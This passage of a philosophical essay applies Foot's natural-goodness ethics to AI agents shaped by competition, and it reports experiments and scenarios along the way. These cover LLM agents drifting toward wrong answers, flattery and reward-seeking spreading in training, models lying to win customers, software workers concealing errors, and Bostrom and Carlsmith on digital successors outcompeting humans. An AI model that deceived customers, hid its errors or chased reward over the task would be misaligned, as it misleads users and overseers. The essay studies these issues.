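A trait can spread under selection because it goes together with something else that helps. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) gives a very clear example. Each population had 20 agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their written instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent did the same sum with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one that had an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

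In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In another, they lost nothing for mistakes but paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote. A third condition had no money, and the researchers removed two agents at random each round to see what copying alone would do. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
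|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In a market that charged agents for the tokens they wrote, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The survivors had instructions such as "You are a silent calculator", and their answers were nearly always wrong, because these models do arithmetic better when they write out the steps. Nobody had told the agents how the market worked or given them any feedback, so they could not have been planning to cheat customers.

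Even if the silent calculators had a life form, Foot would have no reason to call their wrong answers a natural good, although nine answers in ten were wrong. The calculators stayed in business because they wrote little, and an agent that wrote just as little but got its sums right would have done equally well. The errors, like the thumping of a heart, play no part in how the calculators live. Foot may not be able to call the errors a natural defect either, because correct answers did not help the calculators. The customers' standard is different, and by that standard the calculators are very bad.

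Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how such traits spread, using an equation that George Price published in 1970 for evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in one of a model's answers, T the average amount over all its answers, and w the factor by which a step of training multiplies an answer's probability. Then:

change in T = Cov(w, s) + E(w × change in s)

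The first term, a covariance, is positive when training tends to favour answers that have more of the trait. The second is zero if a given answer always has the same amount of the trait, whichever version of the model produces it, as is the case with flattery. Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and a step of training multiplies their probability by 1.1 and that of the others by 0.9. The covariance is (0.5 × 1.1) − (1 × 0.5), or 0.05, so the share of flattering answers rises from 50 to 55 per cent. The calculation is the same whether answers were rewarded for flattery or were rewarded for being correct and also tended to flatter.

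In a simple test with 512 questions and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded only an answer's quality. A trait they had linked to good answers became more common, and one they had linked to poor answers became less common, though neither trait affected the reward. When they rewarded a small language model only for correct arithmetic, the equation also closely predicted how the model's tendency to follow users' wrong suggestions changed.

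Their example from nature is less convincing. They treat the tail of the male long-tailed widowbird as a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. But in the 1982 experiment they cite, males mated more often after a researcher glued extra feathers to their tails. The tail evidently plays a part in the life of widowbirds, much as Foot thought the peacock's does. The experiment is still a good model for testing vices. To find out whether deceit helps a seller, we could remove the false claims from its successful pitches and see whether customers still chose them.

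### When cooperation wins

Selection can also favour traits that we admire. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had 12 agents play a game in pairs. One agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice that amount. Everyone does better if everyone gives, but each agent does better still by keeping its own resources and accepting gifts. After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their strategies after reading those of the survivors. This went on for ten generations.

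The result depended on the model. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three runs out of five, while with GPT-4o resources declined slightly in all five. Small differences at the start may also have mattered. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of its resources on average. In the other two, it gave away 44 and 47 per cent.

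These models are now old, and Vallinder and Hughes couldn't rule out that new Claude agents tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they read, which would have raised cooperation without any selection. Pilgrim and colleagues added their condition without selection to address this problem. Accuracy in that condition drifted from 38 to 67 per cent, which wasn't statistically significant but suggests the problem could be large. Still, the same survival rule went with growing generosity in one population and growing caution in another, so we can't tell from competition alone which traits will win.

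People who train models want to predict this. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. This is the stage of training that makes highly rewarded answers more probable. One trait that worries researchers is reward-seeking, in which a model pursues whatever earns it reward rather than the task itself. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking is more likely to take over when training is more varied.

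The evidence on real models is unsettled. Apollo Research and OpenAI had found that a model sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect. Following earlier work by OpenAI, Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, rewarded one open model for traits such as truthfulness. It also improved in areas outside its training, but the results with other models were much weaker. This kind of training resembles breeding more than open competition, because people choose which traits to reward.

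The experiments therefore support a modest version of the premise, that competition sometimes makes bad behaviour more common, depending on what the competitors start with and what keeps them in the competition. This version is strong enough for the objection, but the objection also requires the bad behaviour to become part of a way of living, which did not happen in the clearest case so far, the silent calculators.

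### Minds that hire out their parts

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described two outcomes more extreme than any experiment has produced. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) presents them as possibilities that we have no strong reason to accept or dismiss. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads compete by hiring specialised modules for more and more of what they do, starting with arithmetic, then language, and finally decisions about their own lives. Uploads that keep doing these things themselves gradually lose ground to more efficient competitors. Eventually, a complete human-like mind may not be the best tool for any work. The result could be a rich and technologically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

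The outsourcers start out as uploaded human beings, and Foot, Hursthouse and Thompson would judge them by the human standard. By that standard, hiring an accountant is not a defect. But practical reason belongs to the human life form, so an upload that had handed over all its decisions and could no longer make any would be badly defective, even if nearly every other upload had done the same.

The systems that come later are harder to judge, because they consist of modules that may never have belonged to any one person. A module that a company rents out for arithmetic seems to be a tool, which we judge by what its customers want. If whole complexes of modules maintained themselves and multiplied in ways nobody had designed, they might have a life form, and Thompson doesn't require consciousness for that. Foot could say that such a complex was sound in the way an oak is. Hursthouse would judge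 it, like a plant, only by its survival and the continuance of its kind. None of the three could call the complex defective for feeling nothing.

Such a complex probably couldn't have vices, though. A vice is a defect of the will, and Thompson thinks that someone who acts intentionally knows what they are doing without having to observe it. Something with no consciousness probably doesn't know anything in this way. If it doesn't act on reasons, calling it sound is like calling a dandelion healthy, and the objection is much weaker. Bostrom is horrified that all this wealth would exist with "nobody there to benefit from it", which could be true even if no individual complex were defective.

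### Workers with nothing but work

In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", workers are still conscious but have lost most of what people enjoy. The most competitive workers do drab, repetitive tasks without a break, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. They have no jokes, friendships, games or music. Because uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, their numbers might double within days, and income per worker would fall until it barely covered the cost of running one. Workers who spent anything on fun would then be at a serious disadvantage.

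A peacock's tail and a good joke both advertise their owner's qualities, but Bostrom doubts that fun would survive as a form of display. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads would not need in order to copy themselves. Uploads could also prove their qualities with fewer resources by letting an auditor inspect them. And some displays aren't worth having, such as the ceremonies in which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

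Whether the workers would be miserable is a separate question. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against answering it by imagining how we would feel in their place. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to the book, lists several considerations: employers would probably select workers who like to work, happiness may or may not make workers more productive, and the workers would not suffer from injuries as we do. The verdict of natural-goodness ethics depends on which sort of worker wins the competition.

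If the workers long for company and never get any, they are like the sheep that overheats because nobody has shorn it. Nothing is wrong with them, but they are living badly, and Foot, Hursthouse and Thompson could all say so. The theory doesn't require us to approve of conditions that prevent a being from living as its kind lives.

Suppose instead that they love the work and want nothing else. If they are still human, Foot could say that they lack something human beings need, since human good includes friendship and family love. Hursthouse could add that they have lost most of our characteristic enjoyments. If they have a life form of their own, neither criticism applies. A cat that takes no pleasure in conversation is not defective, and by the same reasoning a contented worker would not be defective either. The endorsement objection succeeds here, although wanting nothing but work is closer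 to narrowness than to wickedness.

The three philosophers disagree about workers driven by misery. If constant fear of deletion makes workers work harder, and variants without the fear go bankrupt, Thompson could describe this as he would a deer's fear of wolves, saying that the worker fears deletion and so never stops working. By his rule, a fearless worker would then be defective. Foot's test for animals gives the same result. She thought that the good of reasoning beings goes beyond survival, but she would have to find that further good in the workers' own form of life.

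Hursthouse has a better answer, because she counts freedom from pain among the ends by which she evaluates living things, and it limits the others. The workers' fear helps them survive and continue their kind but makes their lives wretched, so she need not call it good even if competition has spread it to every worker.

Hursthouse, however, speaks of *characteristic* freedom from pain. She can hardly require a painless life, since male elephant seals bleed when they fight and deer are often frightened. But if each kind needs only as much freedom from pain as is characteristic of it, a kind whose members are always afraid would seem to need none. To avoid this conclusion, she has to hold that a life full of pain is bad for any creature that feels it, whatever its kind. That is believable, but the standard doesn't come entirely from the life form.

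Selection could also eliminate Hursthouse's third end by eliminating feeling. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, so the inability is clearly a defect in humans. But a program that could detect damage by reading its own error logs might have no use for pain, and if feeling took up computing time, numb workers would need less of it. The first numb workers might be defective if the others still relied on feelings to guide their work. Once the workers' whole way of life had adjusted to numbness, however, the third end would no longer apply to them. Hursthouse can therefore condemn a population of suffering workers, but she has no similar objection to the unfeeling workers that replace them, which are close to being mindless outsourcers.

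### Locusts

In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would happen if some competitors wanted only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls such values locust-like. They bear on what the researcher Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage. For example, if you want a universe full of happiness and your rival wants one full of paperclips, you can copy everything your rival does to gain resources and differ only in how you finally use them.

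Copying doesn't work as well against locusts. Carlsmith imagines a locust that reaches a new galaxy and burns all of it to get to the next one 1 per cent faster. You can't copy this without destroying what you wanted the galaxy for. You also can't agree with the locust to stop, as you might with the maker of paperclips, because it doesn't care about waste. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 per cent, so other agents might hold on to their galaxies anyway. Carlsmith is unsure about the physics, but he suspects that competition pushes all values somewhat towards the locust's, because agents that come to want power for its own sake may do better than those that want it for something else.

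On Thompson's view, locusts could be a rational life form in which the chance to consume more is a basic reason for acting, if such a form is coherent. A locust that spared a galaxy because it was beautiful would then be reasoning badly. But "the locust consumes resources as fast as it can" is only one line of a natural history. Carlsmith points out that locusts would have to build spaceships and keep getting more intelligent, and that they might be conscious. A good locust would therefore need patience, skill and probably some ability to work with others, as well as speed.

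Foot's followers can ask whether expansion is good for the locusts. A deer's speed helps it get food and escape predators, and we take for granted that eating and surviving are good for the deer. In a locust, everything serves expansion, which serves nothing further. Reproduction in plants perhaps serves nothing further either, and Foot does count it as an end. But an oak's reproduction continues a way of living that includes growing, flowering and standing in the sun for centuries. If the locusts' way of living consists only of expanding, they resemble the program whose every part works towards making more copies of the program, and we had no grounds for assuming that copying was good for it. Foot can reasonably decline to call the locusts' expansion good without knowing more about how they live.

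Hursthouse's ends support a more definite criticism, because the continuance of the species is different from outcompeting other lines. Suppose one line of locusts burns every galaxy it reaches and another saves a little of each. The burners get to each new galaxy first, so they soon make up nearly all of the locusts. They leave nothing behind to live on, so they die out when they run out of new galaxies. The savers would have lasted far longer if the burners hadn't beaten them everywhere. Burning then has high fitness but is bad for the kind, like the t haplotype in mice, and Hursthouse could call it a defect in every locust that does it. Her argument holds even if the locusts don't care about their own extinction, and fails only if they never run out of new galaxies.

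### Whom the need for trust protects

Foot defended honesty on the ground that human beings need to be able to rely on one another. If digital descendants also lived in groups, the good functioning of the group would be one of the ends by which they are evaluated on Hursthouse's account, and treachery that wrecked it would be a defect however much it benefited the traitor. For many vices, this answers the objection that natural goodness endorses whatever wins. One such vice is concealment among software workers that still relied on one another's reports.

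But the models in El and Zou's experiment lied while competing to persuade customers and voters, who in real markets would be human beings, with a different life form. Deceiving other life forms is often part of how a life form lives. An anglerfish that attracts prey with its lure is not defective. If we ask only what language models would need from one another, we will find no objection to their misleading us.

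Foot's followers could answer that the relevant group need not be a single species. A natural history of the dog, for example, would be a poor one if it left out the people dogs live with. Similarly, a population of software that lived by selling things to human beings would need customers who believed what it told them, so honesty towards us might be an Aristotelian necessity for it. This reply is sensible, but it may not rule out occasional deception. Some orchids attract pollinators by looking like flowers that have nectar, and they succeed as long as enough other flowers do have it. Even after training, the models' sales pitches contained falsehoods in fewer than 3 cases out of 100. Customers might tolerate that rate indefinitely, in which case a seller that occasionally deceived us could be as free of natural defect as the orchid.

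Selection might also reduce the need for trust within the group. In Bostrom's account, auditors make display unnecessary. They could make much honesty unnecessary too, since nobody has to take your word for something they can check by inspecting your code. The agents in Vallinder and Hughes's game already depended on such information. They could see how a partner had treated others, and how those others had behaved in turn, up to three rounds back. When the researchers cut the record to one round, cooperation increased less among the Claude agents, and the small increase among the Gemini 1.5 Flash agents disappeared.

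Inspection probably can't replace trust completely, because somebody has to believe the auditor, and checking everything takes resources that a group of reliable members could use for other things. Competition between groups may therefore preserve some honesty, but it is less likely to preserve honesty towards those who have nothing to offer. Carlsmith allows that cooperation might survive among locusts because it is useful, but he doubts that they would extend it to the weak. Foot can criticise a wolf that lets the pack down, because wolves need one another for the hunt, but she has no comparable complaint about how wolves treat deer.

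## Judging one life form against another

Digital descendants might outcompete human beings until none of us were left, whereas wolves don't usually wipe out the deer they hunt. This raises the question of whether a world without us would be worse. Under natural goodness, we judge each individual by the standard of its own life form. We can therefore show that a particular person or program is defective, but we can't rank people as a kind above or below programs.

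### Why the judgments don't add up to a scale

Foot's theory judges each living thing by the standard of its own life form, and these judgments don't give us a scale for comparing different life forms. If we marked every living thing out of 100 for how well it met its standard, a healthy louse would get 100 and a lame horse perhaps 80. That wouldn't make the louse the better animal, just as winning a village race doesn't make someone faster than the runner who came fourth at the Olympics.

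Averaging the marks of each life form's members wouldn't show which life form is better. A life form that needs very little has few ways to go wrong, so most bacteria would score full marks. Human beings need justice and temperance as well as healthy hearts, and few of us have everything we need. The umbrella jelly would score near the bottom because nearly all of its eggs never become adults. The averages would reflect only how demanding each standard was and how often accidents happened.

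We can compare particular capacities across kinds. An owl sees better in the dark than a person does, but the person isn't worse for that, because human beings don't live by hunting mice at night. Each of Hursthouse's steps from plants to people adds something to evaluate, such as feelings or the life of a group, but doesn't rank the later kinds above the earlier ones.

Thompson compared a life form with a language. A grammar of Finnish can't be used to judge whether Finnish is better than Old Irish, and nobody considers that a defect in the grammar. But Foot's theory is about moral goodness, and people may face a moral decision about whether to let one life form replace another, so her followers can't dismiss the question of which is better.

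They can answer that the theory does cover human decisions, since a person who helps bring about a replacement acts justly or unjustly, wisely or foolishly. But the theory provides no judgment of the two life forms that would hold regardless of who was deciding. Foot doubted that there were such judgments long before *Natural Goodness*. In "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985), she argued that we have no clear idea of one state of the world being simply better than another, apart from the aims of virtues such as benevolence. Anyone who wants such a judgment has to find a measure that applies across life forms.

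### Success in selection

The simplest measure is success, which makes the better life form the one that wins. This is an example of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* calls prescriptive evolutionary ethics, which uses evolutionary theory to justify or undermine moral claims.

Its best-known defender was the English philosopher Herbert Spencer (1820–1903), who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest". According to *Jungle versus Garden*, Spencer thought that governments should not interfere in competition among human beings, just as no government interferes in competition among other living things. But he believed the most evolved conduct was peaceful and cooperative, and that conduct gained "ethical sanction" as it became less warlike.

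The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, rejected this use of evolution in a lecture at Oxford in 1893. He argued that social progress means checking the struggle for existence at every step and replacing it with an "ethical process", which favours the ethically best people. In the introduction he added to *Evolution and Ethics* in 1894, he explained that the survivors of the struggle are the forms best adapted to the conditions of the time, and the fittest "in that respect, and only in that respect". His examples were the turf, weeds and gorse on the chalk hills of southern England.

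G. E. Moore traced the mistake to the word "fittest" in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). The word only means fittest to survive, though it sounds like fittest for some good purpose. If the earth cooled, a species we consider far lower than ourselves might outlast us, and Darwin's theory would explain this just as well. Moore accepted that evolution might have brought progress, but argued that we could know this only if we already knew what is good, and then we would have little use for evolution as a guide.

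Bostrom makes the same point with the example of a plague that kills every mammal. The plague would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good.

Success may not even produce a ranking. In one species of Californian lizard, males with orange throats take territory from males with blue throats. Yellow-throated males sneak into other males' territories. They get past the orange males, but the blue males guard their mates well enough to keep them out. Each type beats one rival and loses to the other, so none ranks highest.

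Some people nevertheless look forward to our replacement by machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that intelligent machines would win an evolutionary race against our genes, and that we would fade away like aged parents. He thought we could be proud of such descendants. But parents are proud of children who carry on something they care about, and wouldn't be proud of a stranger who drove them out of their house. If the machines kept nothing we value, winning the race would give us no reason to be proud of them.

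Foot could not accept success as a measure for comparing life forms, because it would rank them by fitness, which on her view doesn't determine what is good even within a single life form. She could agree with Moore about this without accepting his theory, which Geach had rejected, that goodness is a non-natural property.

### Welfare and consciousness

Moore noticed that Spencer did not consistently treat success as the standard of value either. When defending his view, Spencer assumed that more life is better only if life is pleasant on the whole. This suggests that pleasure is what matters, and that evolution is at most a sign of where to find it.

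The two measures can give different results. Moore pointed out that a small amount of intensely pleasant life might contain more pleasure than a large amount of life that was only just worth living. For example, if unrestricted copying would produce a billion uploads with one unit of happiness each, while limits on copying would produce ten million with 200 units each, the smaller population would contain far less life but twice as much happiness.

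Bostrom uses a related measure when he judges his mindless outsourcers. He objects that they aren't conscious, not that they are machines, because he thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He observes that we close down companies without feeling that we have wronged them, because we assume that a company has no experiences beyond those of the people in it.

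This lets us say that a world in which unfeeling systems have replaced conscious beings has lost something, a criticism that Foot's theory doesn't allow. But if each of the billion uploads had three units of happiness instead of one, their total would exceed that of the ten million, and the measure would require us to prefer them even if they did nothing but work.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan, quoted in BioEdge (2025), also thinks it would be difficult to find anything except intuition to support making consciousness the dividing line. That isn't a strong objection by itself, since most moral arguments rely on intuition somewhere. But it means this measure may have no firmer foundation than Foot's confidence in justice.

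Utilitarians often explain the measure by imagining an ideal observer who knows about everyone's suffering and cares about all of it equally. In his late lecture *The Human Prejudice*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams asks what it would be like to take on every creature's suffering at once. He thinks it would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would destroy the planet.

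Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu reply that the observer would also take happiness into account. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by arguing that no amount of pleasure would console someone who felt all that pain. But we don't have to feel all the suffering in the world to believe there should be less of it. A doctor allocating hospital beds needs to know how ill each patient is, but would probably do the job worse if she felt all their pain.

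Foot could accept concern for welfare as part of benevolence, which on her view gives human beings reasons to act. A benevolent person would care whether our successors suffered or felt anything at all. But Foot would not accept total welfare as a standard above all the virtues, able to overrule justice. She would also care how we brought about the happier population and whom we would have to wrong to do so.

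### Rational capacity

We could also rank life forms by their powers of thought. Singer appeals to capacities such as self-awareness, rationality and a moral sense to explain why killing a human being is usually more serious than killing another animal. He counts any being with enough of these capacities as a person, whatever its species.

If these capacities matter, having more of them might matter more. According to Grau, Savulescu prefers to treat moral status as a matter of degree, and accepts that this implies cleverer people have more of a right to live. He also suggests that we might have reason to create "vastly superior lives" instead of continuing the human line. This is a more serious argument for replacement than one based on success in selection, because it is based on something we admire in the successors.

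Williams asks why the universe should be better for containing these capacities. People use insecticides, but not because they have established that it is better for humans to flourish than for insects. The variety of insects is among the most spectacular products of evolution. He thinks that calling our capacities "simply better" revives the old belief that human beings have a special importance in the cosmos. We value reason and culture very highly, but we judge them from our own point of view.

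Foot and Thompson have a different objection. If sound practical reason varies from one life form to another, the only part of it we could rank across all of them is the ability to work out means to ends. That ranking would put any sufficiently clever species above us, even one that used its cleverness only to rob the weak.

We could avoid this by including a sense of justice among the capacities we rank, but Thompson would say that we were then judging other life forms by the human standard. A Kantian would disagree, but Kant's view doesn't support a ranking by intelligence either. He thought everyone who can reason has the same dignity, so we would owe a brilliant machine respect, but it would not have a better claim than we do to the world's resources.

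Foot could therefore agree that rational beings have goods that oaks and owls lack, such as keeping a promise or understanding a proof, but not that a better reasoner is always a better kind of thing.

### The human point of view

Williams doesn't replace the measures he rejects with a neutral one. He argues that human beings are important to us and don't also need to be important to the universe. When we hear that people are trapped in a burning building, the fact that they are human beings is already a reason to try to rescue them, and we don't first check how rational or self-aware they are.

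Williams clarifies this reason by imagining benevolent aliens who are much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They offer to painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He then imagines fair-minded aliens who conclude that nothing in this part of the universe will improve until we are gone. Someone who rejects all loyalty to the human species might have to help them. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

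Grau quotes Singer's answer: "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer considers the case fantastic, but thinks that if our removal really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, we should accept it. His answer assumes a standard of what is right that doesn't depend on either side, and Williams denies that there is one.

McMahan makes a more damaging criticism in *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his former supervisor. He argues that a special relationship can give us stronger reasons to help someone, but doesn't make harming others much less wrong. I have more reason to feed my own child than a stranger's, but equally strong reasons not to kill either. He also thinks that belonging to the same species is a very weak relationship, closer to belonging to the same race than to being someone's parent.

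Grau replies to a related charge, that species membership is morally arbitrary, by distinguishing a biological species from our ordinary idea of a human being. Like Sunday Grève, he thinks we would still count people as human if they turned out to be made of silicon, so loyalty to humanity could extend to uploads that lived among us. But this distinction doesn't answer McMahan's point about harm. Loyalty might justify refusing to create our own replacements, or saving a person before a program, but it would not justify tormenting a program that could suffer, or deleting one that wanted to live, just because it wasn't one of us.

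Williams and Foot both deny that we can judge from no particular standpoint. Foot claims that our reasons depend on the human life form, which Thompson thinks we partly know from inside. This doesn't imply that we should favour human beings, since a human reason could be a reason to help a dog. Williams adds loyalty to our species as one of those reasons. Foot could accept this if human beings needed such loyalty to live well. She could also accept McMahan's limit on it, because loyalty that ignored cruelty to outsiders would conflict with the other virtues.

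### Human virtues and the conditions of selection

We don't need to rank life forms to decide which ones to create. People often choose the conditions under which life forms compete. The software workers that concealed their errors spread because somebody had written a scheduling program that favoured clean records. If the company had rewritten the program so that reporting an error never counted against a worker, concealers would have lost their 5 per cent advantage. Human virtues apply to the choice of such a rule because a human being writes it.

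Huxley had a similar idea. *Evolution and Ethics, Revisited* (The New Atlantis, 2015) quotes an earlier essay in which he compared the animal world to a show where well-treated creatures fight and the strongest and most cunning survive to fight again. Huxley wrote that the ethical man "devotes his best energies to the object of setting limits to the struggle".

Huxley also said that the ethical process aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". In 1893, a reviewer in The Spectator preferred this to Huxley's talk of the survival of the ethically best, which would require someone to assess people's relative worth before helping them. The more modest aim is also easier for Foot's followers to adopt, because it doesn't require ranking kinds of being.

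At least three human virtues bear on the choice. Justice requires us to consider the people whom the winners would deceive or displace, and not to wrong the digital beings themselves. Prudence gives us a reason not to start a process that we can't stop and whose results we can't predict. Care for offspring matters if we regard digital descendants as something like children, as Moravec does. Parents who made their children compete for food and kept only the winner would be very bad parents, even if the winner turned out strong and contented.

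Good parents want their children not only to be sound specimens of their kind but also to have friends and enjoy their lives. We can want this for our digital descendants without claiming that a contented worker with no friends would be defective. We would still decide whether to create such workers, and we could reasonably decide not to.

### Bostrom's proposal and its price

Bostrom developed the idea of choosing the conditions of selection into a proposal for the whole future of intelligent life. He wants to protect what he calls eudaemonic agents, which are conscious and still enjoy things like humour, love and games. If other agents would outcompete them by default, there are two ways to prevent this.

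One option is to prevent dangerous competitors from appearing. Uploads could check every copy for errors, but an upload could still change its values by learning or by adding new abilities. Some people alive today would also gladly give up their leisure to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom sees no ethical way to remove them from the population, and he thinks a society that banned all experimentation would stagnate.

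So he would rather change the fitness function, the relationship between an agent's traits and how many copies it leaves. A government could tax outsourcing and use the money to subsidise eudaemonic agents. Outsourcing would then continue where it was most useful, without driving out everything else.

A market might not achieve this on its own. More productive agents might rob the eudaemonic ones or influence the law in their favour, and the values of eudaemonic agents might drift over time. There is also a public goods problem, because a million people may want eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, but each knows that a single contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else.

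A calculation shows why Bostrom thinks one country couldn't solve the problem alone. Suppose a country has equal numbers of outsourcers and eudaemonic agents. Without a tax, the outsourcers multiply by 1.05 in each generation and the eudaemonic agents maintain their numbers. A tax that moves half of this advantage to the eudaemonic agents lets both groups multiply by 1.025, so neither drives out the other. But a neighbouring country that consists only of untaxed outsourcers still multiplies by 1.05. Selection then resumes between the countries, because the neighbour's size relative to the first country grows by a factor of 1.05/1.025, or about 1.024, in each generation and doubles in about 29 generations.

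Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. He admits that creating one could increase other risks, such as permanent oppression everywhere.

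Carlsmith warns that people who argue for strong control usually imagine the best version of it, but might get a totalitarian or merely incompetent version. A world authority could behave like a guild that keeps out newcomers, and end discovery and growth. He compares attempts to suppress future rivals to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

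The comparison is especially awkward for anyone who appeals to care for offspring. Someone who cares for their descendants wouldn't make them fight for survival, but also wouldn't destroy them because they might one day surpass us. Justice likewise limits what the world authority may do to people who have done nothing wrong. Human virtues therefore support some kinds of control and forbid others, and perhaps no permissible kind would be strong enough.

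Carlsmith is also unsure whether control would work. The authority would have to foresee internal conflicts and prevent its own values from drifting, while selection continued at many levels inside it. He still thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against locust-like values, though he allows that a world of locusts might not be worthless.

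### When nobody is in control

There is no singleton now, and there may never be one. Companies and governments make separate choices, which together can create conditions of selection that nobody chose. In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, his 1893 reply to Huxley, Stephen already feared that human effort "may get the worst of it" in a contest with nature.

In that situation, we can still use Foot's theory to judge what each person does. An engineer who knows that a scheduling rule rewards deceit acts badly by using it, and it is no excuse that a competitor would have used it anyway. A politician may have reason to work for an international agreement. But even if everyone acted as well as their circumstances allowed, the competition might still produce a population of robbers. We could call this a disaster for human beings, and a benevolent person would grieve over it, but under Foot's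 theory it might not be the result of anyone's bad choice.

The reply is also limited once the descendants begin to reason for themselves. Williams observes that with other animals the only question is how we should treat them, because they can't argue with us. Digital descendants could argue, and they might ask why they should keep paying a tax that human beings designed to protect creatures like themselves, much as McDowell's wolf asked why he should join the hunt.

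If digital descendants' practical reason included justice, we could appeal to reasons we shared with them. Williams warns that even then, shared principles might not tell two very different kinds of being how to live together, and they might at best agree to leave each other alone. If their practical reason did not include justice, we could only offer them bargains or threats, which would work only while we had something to bargain or threaten with.

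Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give its space colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass this desire on to their descendants. This might keep the peace for a very long time. But a colonist who could reflect on the desire could also ask whether it was a good reason to obey. We could explain our reasons for creating a colonist with this desire, and they might be excellent, but they would be human reasons, and the colonist would be asking for a reason of its own.
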